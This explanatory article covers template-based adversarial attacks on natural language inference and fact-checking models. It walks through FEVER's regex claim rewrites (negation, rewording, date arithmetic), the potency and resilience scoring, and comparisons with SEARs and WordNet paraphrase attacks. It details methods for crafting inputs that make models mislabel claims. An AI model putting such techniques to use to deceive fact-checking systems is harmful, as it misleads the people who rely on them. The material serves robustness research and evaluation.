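# Template attacks on natural language inference and fact-checking models: negation, quantifiers and dates

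## What these models are asked to do, and what a template attack changes

In natural language inference (NLI), a model receives a premise and a hypothesis and returns one of three labels: entailment if the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradiction if the premise rules it out, and neutral if the premise leaves the matter open. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, explained the labels to their annotators with the photo caption "Two dogs are running through a field." The caption entails "There are animals outdoors" and contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch". It is neutral towards "Some puppies are running to catch a stick", because it leaves open whether the dogs are puppies and whether there is a stick.

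Fact verification applies the same decision to factual claims. The claim replaces the hypothesis, the evidence replaces the premise, and the labels become supported, refuted and not enough info. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a claim that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA. Two Wikipedia sentences are needed to support the claim, one that places the riots in Los Angeles County and one that identifies the county as the most populous.

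The FEVER (Fact Extraction and VERification) dataset of Thorne and colleagues adds a step that NLI lacks. An NLI model is given its premise, whereas a FEVER system must first find its evidence in Wikipedia. The FEVER score counts an answer as correct only if the label is right and, for supported and refuted claims, the system has also returned a complete set of correct evidence sentences. Thorne and colleagues' baseline system got 31.87% of test claims right by that measure, and 50.91% when only the label counted. With gold evidence, meaning sentences that human annotators had chosen, the same kind of inference model reached 80.82% on the development set. A fact-checking system can therefore fail on a rewritten claim just because the new wording disrupted the search, and only a test with gold evidence isolates the inference.

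The two tasks are also not fully interchangeable. The same type of model, trained on NLI data built from photo captions instead of on FEVER claims, labelled only 38.54% of FEVER claims correctly when given gold evidence. Guessing gives about 33%.

### Sentences written to order

People wrote most of this data on request. For the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), Bowman and colleagues hired about 2,500 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each worker saw a caption without its photo and wrote one sentence that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false, so the request determined each sentence's label. This produced 570,152 pairs of captions and sentences. About a tenth of the pairs then got labels from four more workers each, and any label with at least three of the five votes became the gold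 label. All five votes agreed on 58% of those pairs, and 2% had no majority.

Captions describe simple visible scenes, so time, belief and possibility hardly come up in SNLI. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, gave that as a reason for building MultiNLI (MNLI). It has about 433,000 pairs, collected from workers in much the same way as SNLI's, but the premises come from ten kinds of written and spoken English, including government reports, travel guides and telephone calls.

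A smaller team of 50 trained annotators wrote and labelled FEVER's claims. An annotator wrote short factual claims from a Wikipedia sentence, then altered them in six ways: paraphrasing, negating, substituting something similar, substituting something dissimilar, making the claim more specific, and making it more general. In a separate round, annotators who did not know the source sentence looked for evidence and chose the label. Of FEVER's 185,445 claims, 93,367 are labelled supported, 43,107 refuted and 48,971 not enough info. The development and test sets have equal numbers of each label, so the imbalance is all in the training data.

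People who have to write one definitely false sentence after another will soon settle into a few reliable methods, the most obvious being to add "not". In trials, Thorne and colleagues found that most annotators had difficulty negating a claim in any other way, so they redesigned the interface to highlight altered claims containing "not" and discourage its use. If "not" appears mainly in refuted claims, a model can score well by learning that association, without ever comparing the claim with the evidence. "Not" is then a surface cue, a feature of the wording that correlates with a label but doesn't determine it. Word overlap between the two texts can also be a surface cue.

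Such cues are strong in SNLI. In *Reverse-engineering NLI*, Blanck, Noble and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) trained a model that scored about 91 out of 100 when given both sentences and about 70 when given only the hypothesis. Guessing would score about 33.

### What the labels record

An NLI label records what a reader would ordinarily conclude, which is a looser standard than logical entailment. SNLI's workers could draw on "what you know about the world", and Williams and colleagues asked for hypotheses that were "necessarily true or appropriate" given the premise. The word "appropriate" allows hypotheses that the premise doesn't strictly entail. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, call this looser standard "entailment by democracy" and trace it to a 2006 proposal by Christopher Manning. Under his proposal,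 a hypothesis follows if an alert, careful, moderately informed person "would be happy to infer" it, and semanticists are expressly excluded as judges.

This puts several kinds of inference under one label. "Tom is tall and thin" entails "Tom is tall" whatever the adjectives mean. "Tom is thin" entails "Tom is not overweight" only because of what "thin" means. "Some students managed to pass the exam" merely suggests that some failed, since a speaker who knew that all had passed would normally have said so. Arkoudas and Batzoglou point out that annotators may treat even that suggestion as an entailment.

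People disagree about what "some" implies, which is a problem for anyone who plans to swap "all" for "some". *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (Jiang and de Marneffe, 2022) discusses a MultiNLI premise in which "some of the most authentic" papyrus is on sale at one village in Cairo. The hypothesis is that this village is the only place to buy authentic papyrus. In a large re-annotation of the data, 39 people called the pair neutral and 41 called it a contradiction. Those who chose contradiction had probably read "some" as "some but not all". Readers can also be lenient. When a hypothesis repeated a statistic from the premise and added "said the report", 97 of 100 people accepted it as entailed, though the premise mentioned no report.

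Dates raise a different difficulty, because two sentences that give different years may not describe the same event. Bowman and colleagues discuss this problem with places. If one sentence says a boat sank in the Pacific and the other says a boat sank in the Atlantic, the pair is a contradiction if both describe the same sinking, and neutral if they don't. SNLI reduces this ambiguity by tying both sentences to one photo, and FEVER by tying each claim to a named entity.

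FEVER's annotators followed written rules for some of these cases, and a few of the rules would surprise an attacker. A person who won five Academy Awards also won three, so lowering the number in a true claim can leave it true. Annotators could flag claims with "many" or "several" as ambiguous. The claim "Shakira is Canadian" gets the label "not enough info" even when the evidence calls her Colombian, because people can hold two citizenships.

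Tighter instructions do help. In *Entailed Between the Lines* (2025), which separates explicit from implied entailment, the majority of expert annotators matched the given label on 94% of the implied entailments. The guidelines in *Lost in Translation, Found in Other Benchmarks* (2026), written for Hebrew sentence pairs, warn that "sounds likely" is not entailment. But Jayaweera and Dorr (2025), in *From Disagreement to Understanding*, argue that much of the disagreement comes from the language itself. "John likes Mary" seems to contradict "John doesn't know Mary", but both can be true if John is a fan and Mary is a film star. No guideline removes that second reading, so an attacker can only avoid sentences where it matters or accept that some of the new labels are open to dispute.

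### Pattern, replacement, label

A template attack consists of a pattern that matches sentences of a certain form, a replacement that builds a new sentence from the matched pieces, and a rule that derives the new label from the old one. An edit is label-preserving if the correct answer stays the same and label-changing if it changes to a different, known answer.

Suppose the evidence is "All twelve of the museum's galleries opened in 2001" and the claim is "All the museum's galleries opened in 2001". The label is supported. (Museum and sentences are invented.)

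| Edit | Replacement | New claim | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | "X opened in Y" becomes "Y was the year in which X opened" | 2001 was the year in which all the museum's galleries opened. | supported |
| Negation | "All" becomes "Not all" | Not all the museum's galleries opened in 2001. | refuted |
| Quantifier swap | "All" becomes "Some of" | Some of the museum's galleries opened in 2001. | supported |
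| Quantifier swap | "All" becomes "None of" | None of the museum's galleries opened in 2001. | refuted |
| Date rewrite | "in 2001" becomes "4 years before 2005" | All the museum's galleries opened 4 years before 2005. | supported |
| Date rewrite, wrong year | "in 2001" becomes "3 years before 2005" | All the museum's galleries opened 3 years before 2005. | refuted |

Blanck and colleagues write the labels in modal logic, and the negation rule follows from one of their readings. In their notation, □ means "in every possible situation" and ◇ means "in at least one". On this reading, premise *a* entails hypothesis *b* when □(*a* → *b*), and contradicts it when □(*a* → ¬*b*). The pair is neutral when ◇(*a* ∧ *b*) and ◇(*a* ∧ ¬*b*) both hold, so that *a* is compatible with both *b* and ¬*b*. Replacing *b* with ¬*b* swaps the conditions for entailment and contradiction and leaves the condition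 for neutral unchanged, so negating a hypothesis swaps those two labels and keeps neutral pairs neutral. No such rule holds for negating the premise. If it is false that two dogs are running through a field, there may or may not be animals outdoors.

The proof assumes that the edit negates the whole sentence, but a pattern that inserts "not" next to the verb may not do that. "All the museum's galleries did not open in 2001" can mean that none did or that not all did. Both readings are false given the evidence above, so the label "refuted" is correct either way. If only half the galleries had opened in 2001, the evidence would refute the original claim, and the edited claim would be false if it meant that none opened but true if it meant that not all did.

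Quantifier swaps depend on the old label too. Changing "all" to "some" preserves the label when the evidence supports the original claim, provided readers don't take "some" to mean "not all". When the evidence refutes the original, the new label could be either one. Suppose the original claim is that all the galleries opened in 2001. If only half did, the "some" version is supported, but if all of them opened in 2010, it is refuted. A careful attacker therefore restricts the template to supported claims or rechecks the evidence. Date rewrites need only arithmetic, and their labels are about as reliable as template labels can be, though hardly anyone writes "4 years before 2005".

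Reversing the order of two contradictory sentences does not always preserve the contradiction in practice, though one would expect it to. Blanck and colleagues reversed SNLI pairs that their model had correctly labelled as contradictions. The model repeated the label for only 79.5% of them and labelled nearly all the rest neutral. In half of a sample of 50 such neutral verdicts, the reversed pair had "the man" (or a similar phrase) in the first sentence and "a man" in the second, so the swap had made it less clear that both sentences concern the same person.

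### Cheaper, freer and riskier attacks

Templates are one of several ways to make hard test sentences. Thorne and Vlachos (2019), in *Adversarial attacks against Fact Extraction and VERification*, compare these methods by how far they can be automated and how likely they are to break the grammar or accidentally change the label. Writing each example by hand gives the most trustworthy labels but is expensive and hard to scale.

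Character noise (swapped, missing or extra letters) takes almost no effort to add, and one wrong letter rarely changes what a sentence means, so the original label usually still applies. The result is harder to interpret, because the model may have failed on the misspelling alone. The survey *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2025) reports that typing errors were among the most disruptive of 17 changes in one test of fact-checking models, including large language models. That is a useful warning for anyone who runs such a system, but it doesn't show whether the models understand "not".

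Automatic paraphrase gives much more variety but is far less reliable. Thorne and Vlachos cite an error analysis of one paraphrase generator in which 17.7 to 22.3% of the outputs were not paraphrases and 14.0 to 19.3% were ungrammatical. Somebody therefore has to check every sentence before a model's error on it can count as evidence, which takes up most of the effort saved by not writing the sentences by hand.

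An attacker can also use the target model's predictions to guide the search, trying word substitutions and keeping those that push the model towards a wrong answer. This finds weaknesses that nobody thought to write a rule for, but it requires repeated access to the model's outputs. It also favours any edit that flips the prediction, including edits that change the meaning and make the new prediction correct. Filtering for similar sentences doesn't solve this, because a small edit such as replacing "some" with "none" can change the correct label. Thorne and Vlachos make this point about a related generator whose outputs most judges found similar to the originals.

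Writing the rules for a template attack takes a person some hours, but generating each sentence after that takes almost no time. The labels are mostly reliable; human checkers accepted 90% of a sample of Thorne and Vlachos's output. A follow-up study by Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, *Evaluating adversarial attacks against multiple fact verification systems*, therefore includes the correctness of the examples in an attack's score. Template sentences vary little, so ten thousand from one rule are closer to one observation than to ten thousand. If the rule produces an odd turn of phrase, the model may be failing on the phrase rather than on the negation or the date inside it.

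### Three generations of models

The models targeted by these attacks changed a great deal between 2016 and 2026. Many of the early ones used an LSTM (long short-term memory network), attention, or both. An LSTM processes a sentence word by word and updates a running summary, while attention weighs each word of one text against the words of the other. The decomposable attention model in the FEVER baseline relied on attention. ESIM (Enhanced Sequential Inference Model) combined attention with LSTMs and, in tests by Williams and colleagues, scored 86.7% on SNLI and 72.3% on the MultiNLI genres it had trained on. They also tested a model that adds up the word vectors in each sentence and ignores word order. It represents "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog" identically, but still scored 80.6% on SNLI.

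From 2018 the standard tool was the fine-tuned encoder, such as BERT or its successor RoBERTa. An encoder first trains on a large body of unlabelled text, largely by filling in missing words, and then on labelled pairs from one dataset. Fine-tuning starts with a model that captures far more about language than an LSTM did, but it still reinforces whatever predicts the labels in SNLI or FEVER, including the cues.

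A prompted large language model can skip that stage. The user describes the task in words, with no examples (zero-shot) or a few (few-shot). *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) uses typically short prompts, in which the model has to label the relationship between two sentences as "entailment" or "other". With only those two options, an edit that turns a neutral pair into a contradiction leaves the correct answer unchanged, so the wording of the prompt affects which attacks a test can detect. Because the model has not been fine-tuned on FEVER, an error on a rewritten FEVER claim is harder to attribute to the habits of FEVER's annotators, unless the dataset was in the model's pre-training text.

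Some of these models answer at once and others work through intermediate steps first. A chain-of-thought prompt is meant to request these steps explicitly, though one prompt in the metaphor study carries that name and tells the model to answer only yes or no. Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o-series and DeepSeek's R1, learn to work through steps in training. Arkoudas and Batzoglou describe them as models trained with reinforcement learning that spend extra computation on each question to get better answers. Given "4 years before 2005", a reasoning model can write out the subtraction, get 2001 and compare that with the evidence, whereas the decomposable attention model could only align the words "4" and "2005" with "2001".

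## Regular-expression rewrites of FEVER claims

In March 2019, Thorne and Vlachos published a set of rules for rewriting FEVER claims as a sample entry for the attack round of the FEVER 2.0 contest. That November, at the EMNLP conference, Thorne and colleagues presented a revised set and compared it with two automatic attacks. The two papers' results look alike but come from different experiments. The March results are mainly for 65 rules on FEVER's development data, and the November results are for 61 rules on test data.

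Both studies attacked the same six systems. Four, known by their team names UNC, UCL, Athene and Papelo, had taken the top places in the first FEVER contest. The other two were baselines that searched Wikipedia with TF-IDF, which measures shared words and gives more weight to rare ones. One baseline then judged the claim with decomposable attention and the other with ESIM.

### From frequent word pairs to rules

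Thorne and Vlachos suspected that FEVER's annotators had reused a small stock of sentence forms. They counted pairs of adjacent words in the training claims and found "is a", "an American", "was born", "directed by" and "starred in" among the most frequent. *Evidence-based verification and correction of textual claims* (Thorne, 2022) lists the counts. "Is a" occurs 14,254 times, or about 13 times for every 100 supported and refuted training claims. "Was born" occurs 3,173 times and "an American" 2,534 times. "Is not" occurs only 1,466 times, about a tenth as often as "is a".

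Thorne and Vlachos then wrote regular expressions, which are search patterns for text, to match the common forms. The pattern `(.+) is a (.+)` matches any claim that contains "is a", and stores the words before it as `$1` and the words after it as `$2`. A template such as `There exists a $2 called $1` puts these into a new sentence. This works on FEVER because annotators had to write short claims about one aspect of one named entity, so `$1` is usually the entity and `$2` the property.

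Of the 65 rules in the March set, 23 reword the claim and keep its label, 19 add a simple negation, and 23 both reword and negate the claim, which Thorne and Vlachos call complex negation. Some of the simple negations also add "certainly" or "definitely". The November set has 19 rewordings, 19 simple negations and 23 complex negations.

The rules change only the claim, so nobody has to search Wikipedia for evidence again. Negating a claim swaps the labels "supported" and "refuted". The rules reword claims labelled "not enough info" but do not negate them. Negation should in principle leave that label unchanged, but Thorne considers the result unreliable unless somebody annotates the evidence again. "Not enough info" is therefore never the right answer to a negated claim, which affects the scores.

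On the development data, 2,708 of 9,999 claims matched at least one pattern. They yielded 29,495 new claims, or nearly eleven versions of each.

### Three rules at work

*UKP-Athene* (Hanselowski, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) quotes the FEVER claim "Down With Love is a 2003 comedy film." The first rule turns it into "There exists a 2003 comedy film called Down With Love" and leaves the label unchanged.

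"There exists" is the only quantifier in the attack, and adding it doesn't change what the claim asserts. In logic, the rule rewrites *Y*(*x*) as the equivalent formula ∃*z* (*z* = *x* ∧ *Y*(*z*)). No rule replaces "all" with "some" or "none", so the results don't show whether a model can tell those words apart.

The English versions are slightly less equivalent than the formulas, because "called" refers to a name, which two things can share. *Team Papelo* (Malon, 2019) mentions that a governor of Texas and an Australian actress were both named Ann Richards. A claim that the governor was an actress may be false, but "There exists an actress called Ann Richards" is true whichever woman the annotator meant.

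The second rule matches `(.+) was an (.+)` and returns `$1 was not an $2`. In FEVER's annotation guidelines, "Neil Armstrong was an astronaut in 2013" is an example of a claim that evidence can refute, because Armstrong was dead by then. The rule changes it to "Neil Armstrong was not an astronaut in 2013" and labels it "supported". The present-tense version of the rule applies to "Bullitt is a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni", an example from Thorne and Vlachos. According to the evidence, Peter Yates directed the movie and D'Antoni produced it, so the original claim is refuted and "Bullitt is not a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni" is supported.

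The third rule turns claims of the form "X was directed by Y" into "There is a movie called X which wasn't directed by Y". If we shorten the Bullitt claim to "Bullitt was directed by Phillip D'Antoni", the rule returns "There is a movie called Bullitt which wasn't directed by Phillip D'Antoni", which is again supported. The rule also adds the claim that Bullitt is a movie, which the evidence happens to confirm. If X were a television episode, the label could be wrong.

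Some negation rules reliably reverse only one of the two labels, supported or refuted. For example, one rule changes "X was born in Y" to "X was never born". If the evidence supports the birthplace, it refutes the new claim. But if the evidence refutes the birthplace, the new claim is still false, because the person was born somewhere else. In the longer list of 103 rules published in 2022, Thorne therefore restricts this rule to supported claims.

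The negations in that list also include changing "an American" to "a Canadian" in supported claims. This conflicts with FEVER's guideline on dual citizenship, since an American can also be Canadian.

### Formulas for scoring systems and attacks

Let *y* be a claim's correct label, *ŷ* the predicted label, *E*₁, …, *E*ₖ the sets of evidence that annotators accepted, and *Ê* the set of sentences that the system returned. The answer counts as correct when

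*ŷ* = *y*, and either *y* = "not enough info" or *E*ᵢ ⊆ *Ê* for at least one *i*.

FEVER score = number of correct answers / number of claims.

The claim "Lily James has been on TV", for instance, has two acceptable sets of evidence. One is a single sentence about her role in the television series *Just William*. The other is a pair of sentences, one that puts her in *Downton Abbey* and one that identifies it as a television series. A system that returns only the first sentence of that pair gets no credit, even if it answers "supported".

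To score an attack *a*, Thorne and colleagues first estimate its correctness rate from a blind check of about 100 examples:

*c*ₐ = examples that are grammatical, rightly labelled and within FEVER's guidelines / examples checked.

They then run *n* systems on the attack. With *f*(*s*, *a*) as the FEVER score of system *s*,

Potency(*a*) = *c*ₐ × (1/*n*) × Σₛ (1 − *f*(*s*, *a*)).

Raw potency is the same quantity with *c*ₐ set to 1, which makes it the average error rate. (The March study calls the raw figure "potency" and the scaled one "adjusted potency".) A system's resilience is its average score across the attacks, with more weight on attacks that produce sound examples:

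Resilience(*s*) = Σₐ *c*ₐ × *f*(*s*, *a*) / Σₐ *c*ₐ.

Resilience measures how well a system scores under attack, not how many points it loses. The two baselines lost the fewest points to the rules in November, 9.41 and 12.11, but came last in resilience because their scores were already low before the attack.

### The rules against two automatic attacks

The first rival method was SEARs, from *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018). It paraphrases sentences by translating them into another language and back, and keeps the paraphrases that change the target model's answer. It then turns the changed words into general replacement rules, such as "movie" to "film", and selects a small set of rules that causes many errors with little duplication.

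Thorne and colleagues generated SEARs in three ways. The first used the predictions of UNC's system on all 9,999 development claims and took more than two months. The second used its predictions on a sample of 1,000 and took about a day. The third reused rules that Ribeiro and colleagues had found by attacking a model that classifies film reviews.

The second rival attack replaced nouns and adjectives with synonyms from WordNet, a database that groups words by sense, and then translated the claim into a foreign language and back. The table gives the November results on 1,000 claims per attack, with equal numbers of each label.

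| Attack | Raw potency (%) | Correctness rate (%) | Potency (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 63.16 | 89.5 | 56.53 |
| Unmodified claims | 44.79 | 97.0 | 43.46 |
| SEARs, all development claims | 57.84 | 62.5 | 36.15 |
| SEARs, sample of 1,000 | 53.90 | 55.0 | 29.65 |
| SEARs, film reviews | 47.36 | 50.0 | 23.68 |
| WordNet paraphrase | 65.64 | 34.0 | 22.32 |

The rules easily have the highest potency, at 56.53%. But ordinary FEVER claims, with no attack, have a potency of 43.46% (second row). That is about three-quarters of the rules' score, so most of that score comes from errors the systems were already making.

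Comparing scores on the same claims before and after rewriting gives a better estimate of the damage than the raw potency of 63.16%. The six systems' average FEVER score fell from 55.6% on the claims that the rules matched to 36.8% on the rewritten versions. This loss of about 19 points is roughly a third of the raw potency. For the four contest systems alone, the average fell from 68.2% to 45.5%, or nearly 23 points.

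The WordNet attack shows why Thorne and colleagues wanted a correctness rate. It caused the most errors, but two-thirds of its sentences were faulty. Some used a synonym for the wrong sense of a word, and some replaced a name with a pronoun, which FEVER forbids because a system can't look up "he" in Wikipedia. SEARs often replaced "a" with "the", altered quantifiers or dropped "only", any of which can change the correct label.

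Multiplying by the correctness rate is a rough correction, however. It assumes that systems fail equally often on sound and faulty examples, but a system that classifies a mislabelled claim correctly is scored as wrong. In the WordNet attack, 66% of the examples were faulty and the error rate was 65.64%, so every error could have fallen on a faulty example.

The same worst-case assumption affects the hand-written rules much less. At most 10.5 points of their 63.16 could come from faulty examples. That leaves at least 52.7 points of genuine error, which is still more than the 44.79 for unmodified claims. These bounds are approximate because each correctness rate comes from only about 100 checked examples.

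### Did the models ignore "not"?

Thorne and Vlachos also ran the two baseline inference models with gold evidence, which removes search errors, and split the results by rule type. These results come from the March study, which used 65 rules and development data.

| Model, with gold evidence | Type of rule | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable attention | Rewording | 88.69 | 76.80 |
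| Decomposable attention | Simple negation | 89.03 | 56.97 |
| Decomposable attention | Complex negation | 88.50 | 48.85 |
| ESIM | Rewording | 88.27 | 72.11 |
| ESIM | Simple negation | 88.65 | 57.93 |
| ESIM | Complex negation | 86.49 | 53.91 |

Unfamiliar wording alone can cause some of the loss, since rewordings that keep the label lower one model's score by 12 points and the other's by 16. Negation lowers the scores by about twice as much or more.

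The models can't have ignored "not" every time. Decomposable attention answered 89.03% of the claims correctly before the simple negations. If it had repeated all its old answers, every correct one would have become wrong, because the correct label had changed. Only its old mistakes could have become right, and only where it had confused "supported" with "refuted". Its accuracy would have been at most 10.97%, but it was 56.97%. For complex negations, the same reasoning gives a maximum of 11.5%, but Thorne and Vlachos measured 48.85%.

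Alternatively, the models may have used "not" as a surface cue for "refuted". A model that answered "refuted" to every negated claim would be right whenever the original claim was supported. If the two labels are equally common, its accuracy would be 50%, which is close to all four results for negation.

Several other behaviours also lead to an accuracy of about half. A model could answer "supported" every time, guess between the two labels, or ignore "not" in some sentences and handle it properly in others. For decomposable attention, ignoring "not" in about two claims out of five would be enough. The table shows the expected results for each pattern, assuming balanced labels and an original accuracy of 89% on both.

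| Behaviour on negated claims | Accuracy on claims that are now refuted | Accuracy on claims that are now supported | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always repeats the old answer | at most 11% | at most 11% | at most 11% |
| Always answers "refuted" | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Always answers "supported" | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Ignores "not" in two claims out of five | about 58% | about 58% | about 58% |

The two middle columns would settle the matter, but filling them in requires a confusion table, which counts the predicted labels for each correct label, and neither study includes one. The balance of labels in the breakdown is also unknown, because the breakdown covers all the generated claims and not a balanced sample. If 57% of the simple negations had the new label "refuted", a model that always answered "refuted" would score 57%.

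The figures show that both models handled negation badly, but not whether they overlooked "not" or overreacted to it. Thorne and Vlachos suggest that the models may depend on word overlap, which "not" hardly changes. But a model that relied on overlap alone would mostly repeat its old answers, and the scores are far too high for that.

The rewrites also lowered the scores of fine-tuned encoders. Thorne later tested newer models on the enlarged set of 103 rules, using gold evidence. BERT fell from 85.37% to 61.96% and RoBERTa from 86.92% to 67.37%, while a retrained ESIM fell from 76.82% to 49.15%. These totals combine rewordings with negations, so they don't show how much of the encoders' drop was due to negation.

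### Search held up, but two systems had a favourite answer

The November study measured each full system's recall, the share of the annotators' evidence it found, before and after the rules were applied. Resilience in the last column covers the rules, the three versions of SEARs and the WordNet attack.

| System | Evidence recall (%) | FEVER score (%) | Resilience (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papelo | 71.47 → 50.00 | 73.87 → 56.36 | 58.66 |
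| UNC | 78.07 → 71.62 | 68.77 → 48.85 | 51.09 |
| UCL | 80.78 → 75.98 | 67.37 → 45.25 | 50.06 |
| Athene | 86.04 → 80.93 | 62.76 → 31.53 | 43.98 |
| TF-IDF + ESIM | 45.50 → 39.20 | 32.83 → 20.72 | 26.86 |
| TF-IDF + decomposable attention | 45.50 → 39.20 | 27.73 → 18.32 | 22.28 |

Recall fell by only five to six points in every system but Papelo. The rules mostly reorder the claim and add common words such as "there" and "called", which carry little weight in a search. They keep the names and other rare words that lead a system to the right page. The baselines' TF-IDF also counted pairs of adjacent words, and the reordering breaks up some of these pairs, which may explain part of the baselines' small loss.

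A rule could have done more harm by disrupting Athene's search for Wikipedia titles. Hanselowski and colleagues' system searched for each noun phrase in a claim, and also for all the words before the main verb. It needed the second step for "Down With Love is a 2003 comedy film", because the parser recognised only "Love" and "a 2003 comedy film" as noun phrases. That step would miss the title in "There exists a 2003 comedy film called Down With Love", where the only word before the main verb is "There". However, the system also searched for the claim as a whole, and most titles are ordinary noun phrases.

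Athene therefore still retrieved the right sentences most of the time, but its FEVER score halved. Thorne and colleagues examined its answers and found that most were "supported". Its label accuracy of 36.84% is consistent with that, since the test claims were split equally among the three labels and labelling every claim "supported" would be right a third of the time.

The habit also explains why Athene was the only system in the March results that lost more on rewordings than on negations. Its label accuracy after the rules were applied was 40.32% on rewordings, 56.95% on simple negations and 53.00% on complex ones. "Supported" is one of three possible answers to a reworded claim but one of two to a negated claim, so the habit gives the right label more often on negations.

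Decomposable attention with gold evidence scored almost exactly the same on simple negations, at 56.97%. A system that gives the same answer to nearly every claim can evidently reach an accuracy in the high fifties.

Neither study explains why Athene tended to predict "supported". Thorne and colleagues counted more supported claims in FEVER's training data than the other two kinds combined, and this imbalance is one possible cause. A model that can't interpret an odd sentence may default to the most common label. But the other systems were also trained on FEVER, and nobody reports the same tendency in them.

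Papelo tended towards a different label. It uses one entailment classifier both to choose the evidence and to label the claim. According to Malon, the classifier compares the claim separately with every retrieved sentence, about 128 per claim on average. The system labels the claim "supported" if any sentence supports it, "refuted" if none supports it but at least one refutes it, and "not enough info" otherwise, in which case it returns no evidence.

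When unfamiliar wording prevents the classifier from recognising the relevant sentence, Papelo loses both the evidence and the label. Its recall dropped by 21 points as it returned fewer sentences, while its precision (the share of returned sentences that were correct) rose from 95.42% to 97.93%. Its training biased it towards returning few sentences, since 93% of Malon's training pairs of claim and sentence were neutral.

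The scoring then rewards the fallback, because a third of the claims in the balanced test sample have the label "not enough info" and such answers need no evidence. If Papelo got all of those right, it needed only about 35% of the supported and refuted claims to reach its score of 56.36%. This helped Papelo, which had finished fourth in the original contest, take first place in resilience.

On negated claims the fallback is always wrong, and the ranking reverses. In the March breakdown, Papelo's FEVER score on complex negations was 28.81%, the lowest of the four contest systems. UNC scored 40.67%, UCL 41.86%, and Athene, which ranked last of the four in resilience, 46.45%. The order on simple negations was nearly the same, with Athene first and Papelo last. People checking facts with these systems might well prefer an unhelpful "not enough info" to a false "supported", so Papelo's resilience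 has some practical value, but it isn't evidence that Papelo understood the rewritten claims.

There is also an unexplained gap of nearly 15 points between Papelo's reported scores before the attack. Malon reported a FEVER score of 58.44% on the contest's development set, but Thorne and Vlachos measured 72.99% with the released model on half of the same set. Training on some of these claims could have raised the released model's score, but Thorne and Vlachos say that only UCL's model had trained on any of them.

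### Sentences that the rules got wrong

A regular expression matches strings of characters without checking grammar or meaning. The claim "Chinatown's producer is a Gemini" fits the pattern "X is a Y", so the rule returned "There is a Gemini called Chinatown's producer". This rewrite makes sense only if the words before "is a" are a name, but here they are a description.

Thorne and Vlachos rejected 30 of the 300 generated claims that they checked. One had inherited a grammatical mistake from the original claim, and eight came from sentences too complex for the rules. The other 21 resulted from a template that used "it" for people. Such a template turns the FEVER claim "Akshay Kumar is an actor" into "There is an actor, it is called Akshay Kumar". The 2022 list fixes this by testing whether the claim is about a person and using "they" if so.

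Faults of this kind are easy to find and repair because they recur in the same form. Awkward but grammatical sentences are harder to deal with. One template in the 2022 list would turn "Colin Firth was born in 1960" into "1960 is the approximate time at which the person Colin Firth started living". This counts as correct because the sentence is grammatical and the label is right, but hardly anyone would write it. The simple negations mostly avoid this problem, because "Bullitt is not a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni" is ordinary English.

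A version of the rules was also a weaker attack than all three qualifying entries in the FEVER 2.0 contest, with a potency of 49.68% (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2019, *The Second Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER2.0) Shared Task*).

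## Rewritten dates in the FEVER 2.0 contest

In the FEVER 2.0 contest of 2019, some teams built fact-checking systems, others wrote claims to break them, and in a final phase teams could repair the systems. The organisers, Thorne and colleagues, ran eight systems in the build phase: four from the first contest (UNC, UCL, Athene and Papelo), the FEVER baseline, and three new ones (DOMLIN, GPLSI and CUNLP).

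In the break phase, a team could submit up to 1,000 new claims, with equal numbers of each label. It could test a sample of 50 on the running systems twice a day and see the systems' FEVER scores. The organisers checked the claims, gave half to the fixers and kept the other half for the final test. Fixers could retrain their systems on the released half or change how the systems worked.

Only CUNLP, a team led from Columbia University, took part in all three phases. *DeSePtion* (Hidey, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2020) describes the team's attacks and repair. The team submitted 1,000 claims of seven kinds, 258 of which were existing FEVER claims with a rewritten date.

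### Three ways to write 2001

The date attack uses claims from FEVER's development data that contain "in" followed by a date. Simple rules turn each one into seven new claims, using arithmetic, a range or a description in words. The table shows what a model has to work out when the evidence gives the year 2001. The last column has a similar phrase that would make the claim false.

| Rewrite of "in 2001" | What the model must compute | Similar phrase, opposite label |
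|---|---|---|
| 4 years before 2005 | 2005 − 4 = 2001, which equals the year in the evidence | 4 years after 2005 |
| before 2008 | 2001 < 2008 | after 2008 |
| in the first decade of the 21st century | the decade runs from 2001 to 2010, which includes 2001 | in the first decade of the 20th century |

For the arithmetic version, a model has to interpret "4 years before 2005" by subtracting 4 years from 2005, because the claim no longer contains the "2001" that appears in the evidence. A model that compares the two written years finds 2005 in the claim and 2001 in the evidence, and may wrongly predict a contradiction. A model that ignores the numbers and matches the remaining words gets this claim right, but it would also accept "4 years after 2005".

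The range version requires checking which date comes first instead of whether the dates match. The years 2008 and 2001 differ, but that doesn't make "before 2008" false. Thorne and colleagues mention another range from the same attack, "between 1999 and 2003", which requires two comparisons.

The verbal version has no year in digits, so the model must first convert the phrase into a span of years. Strictly, the first decade of the 21st century ran from 2001 to 2010, but many people would count it as 2000 to 2009. Both spans include 2001, while 2000 and 2010 each fall in only one, so readers could dispute the label if the same rewrite were applied to "in 2000" or "in 2010".

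Only the arithmetic version preserves the claim's meaning. The other two make the claim less specific, so a false claim can become true. For a museum that opened in 2005, changing "opened in 2001" to "opened before 2008" makes the claim true, and an attacker who copied the old label would mislabel it. The contest's annotators accepted 81.44% of the Columbia team's claims across all seven kinds.

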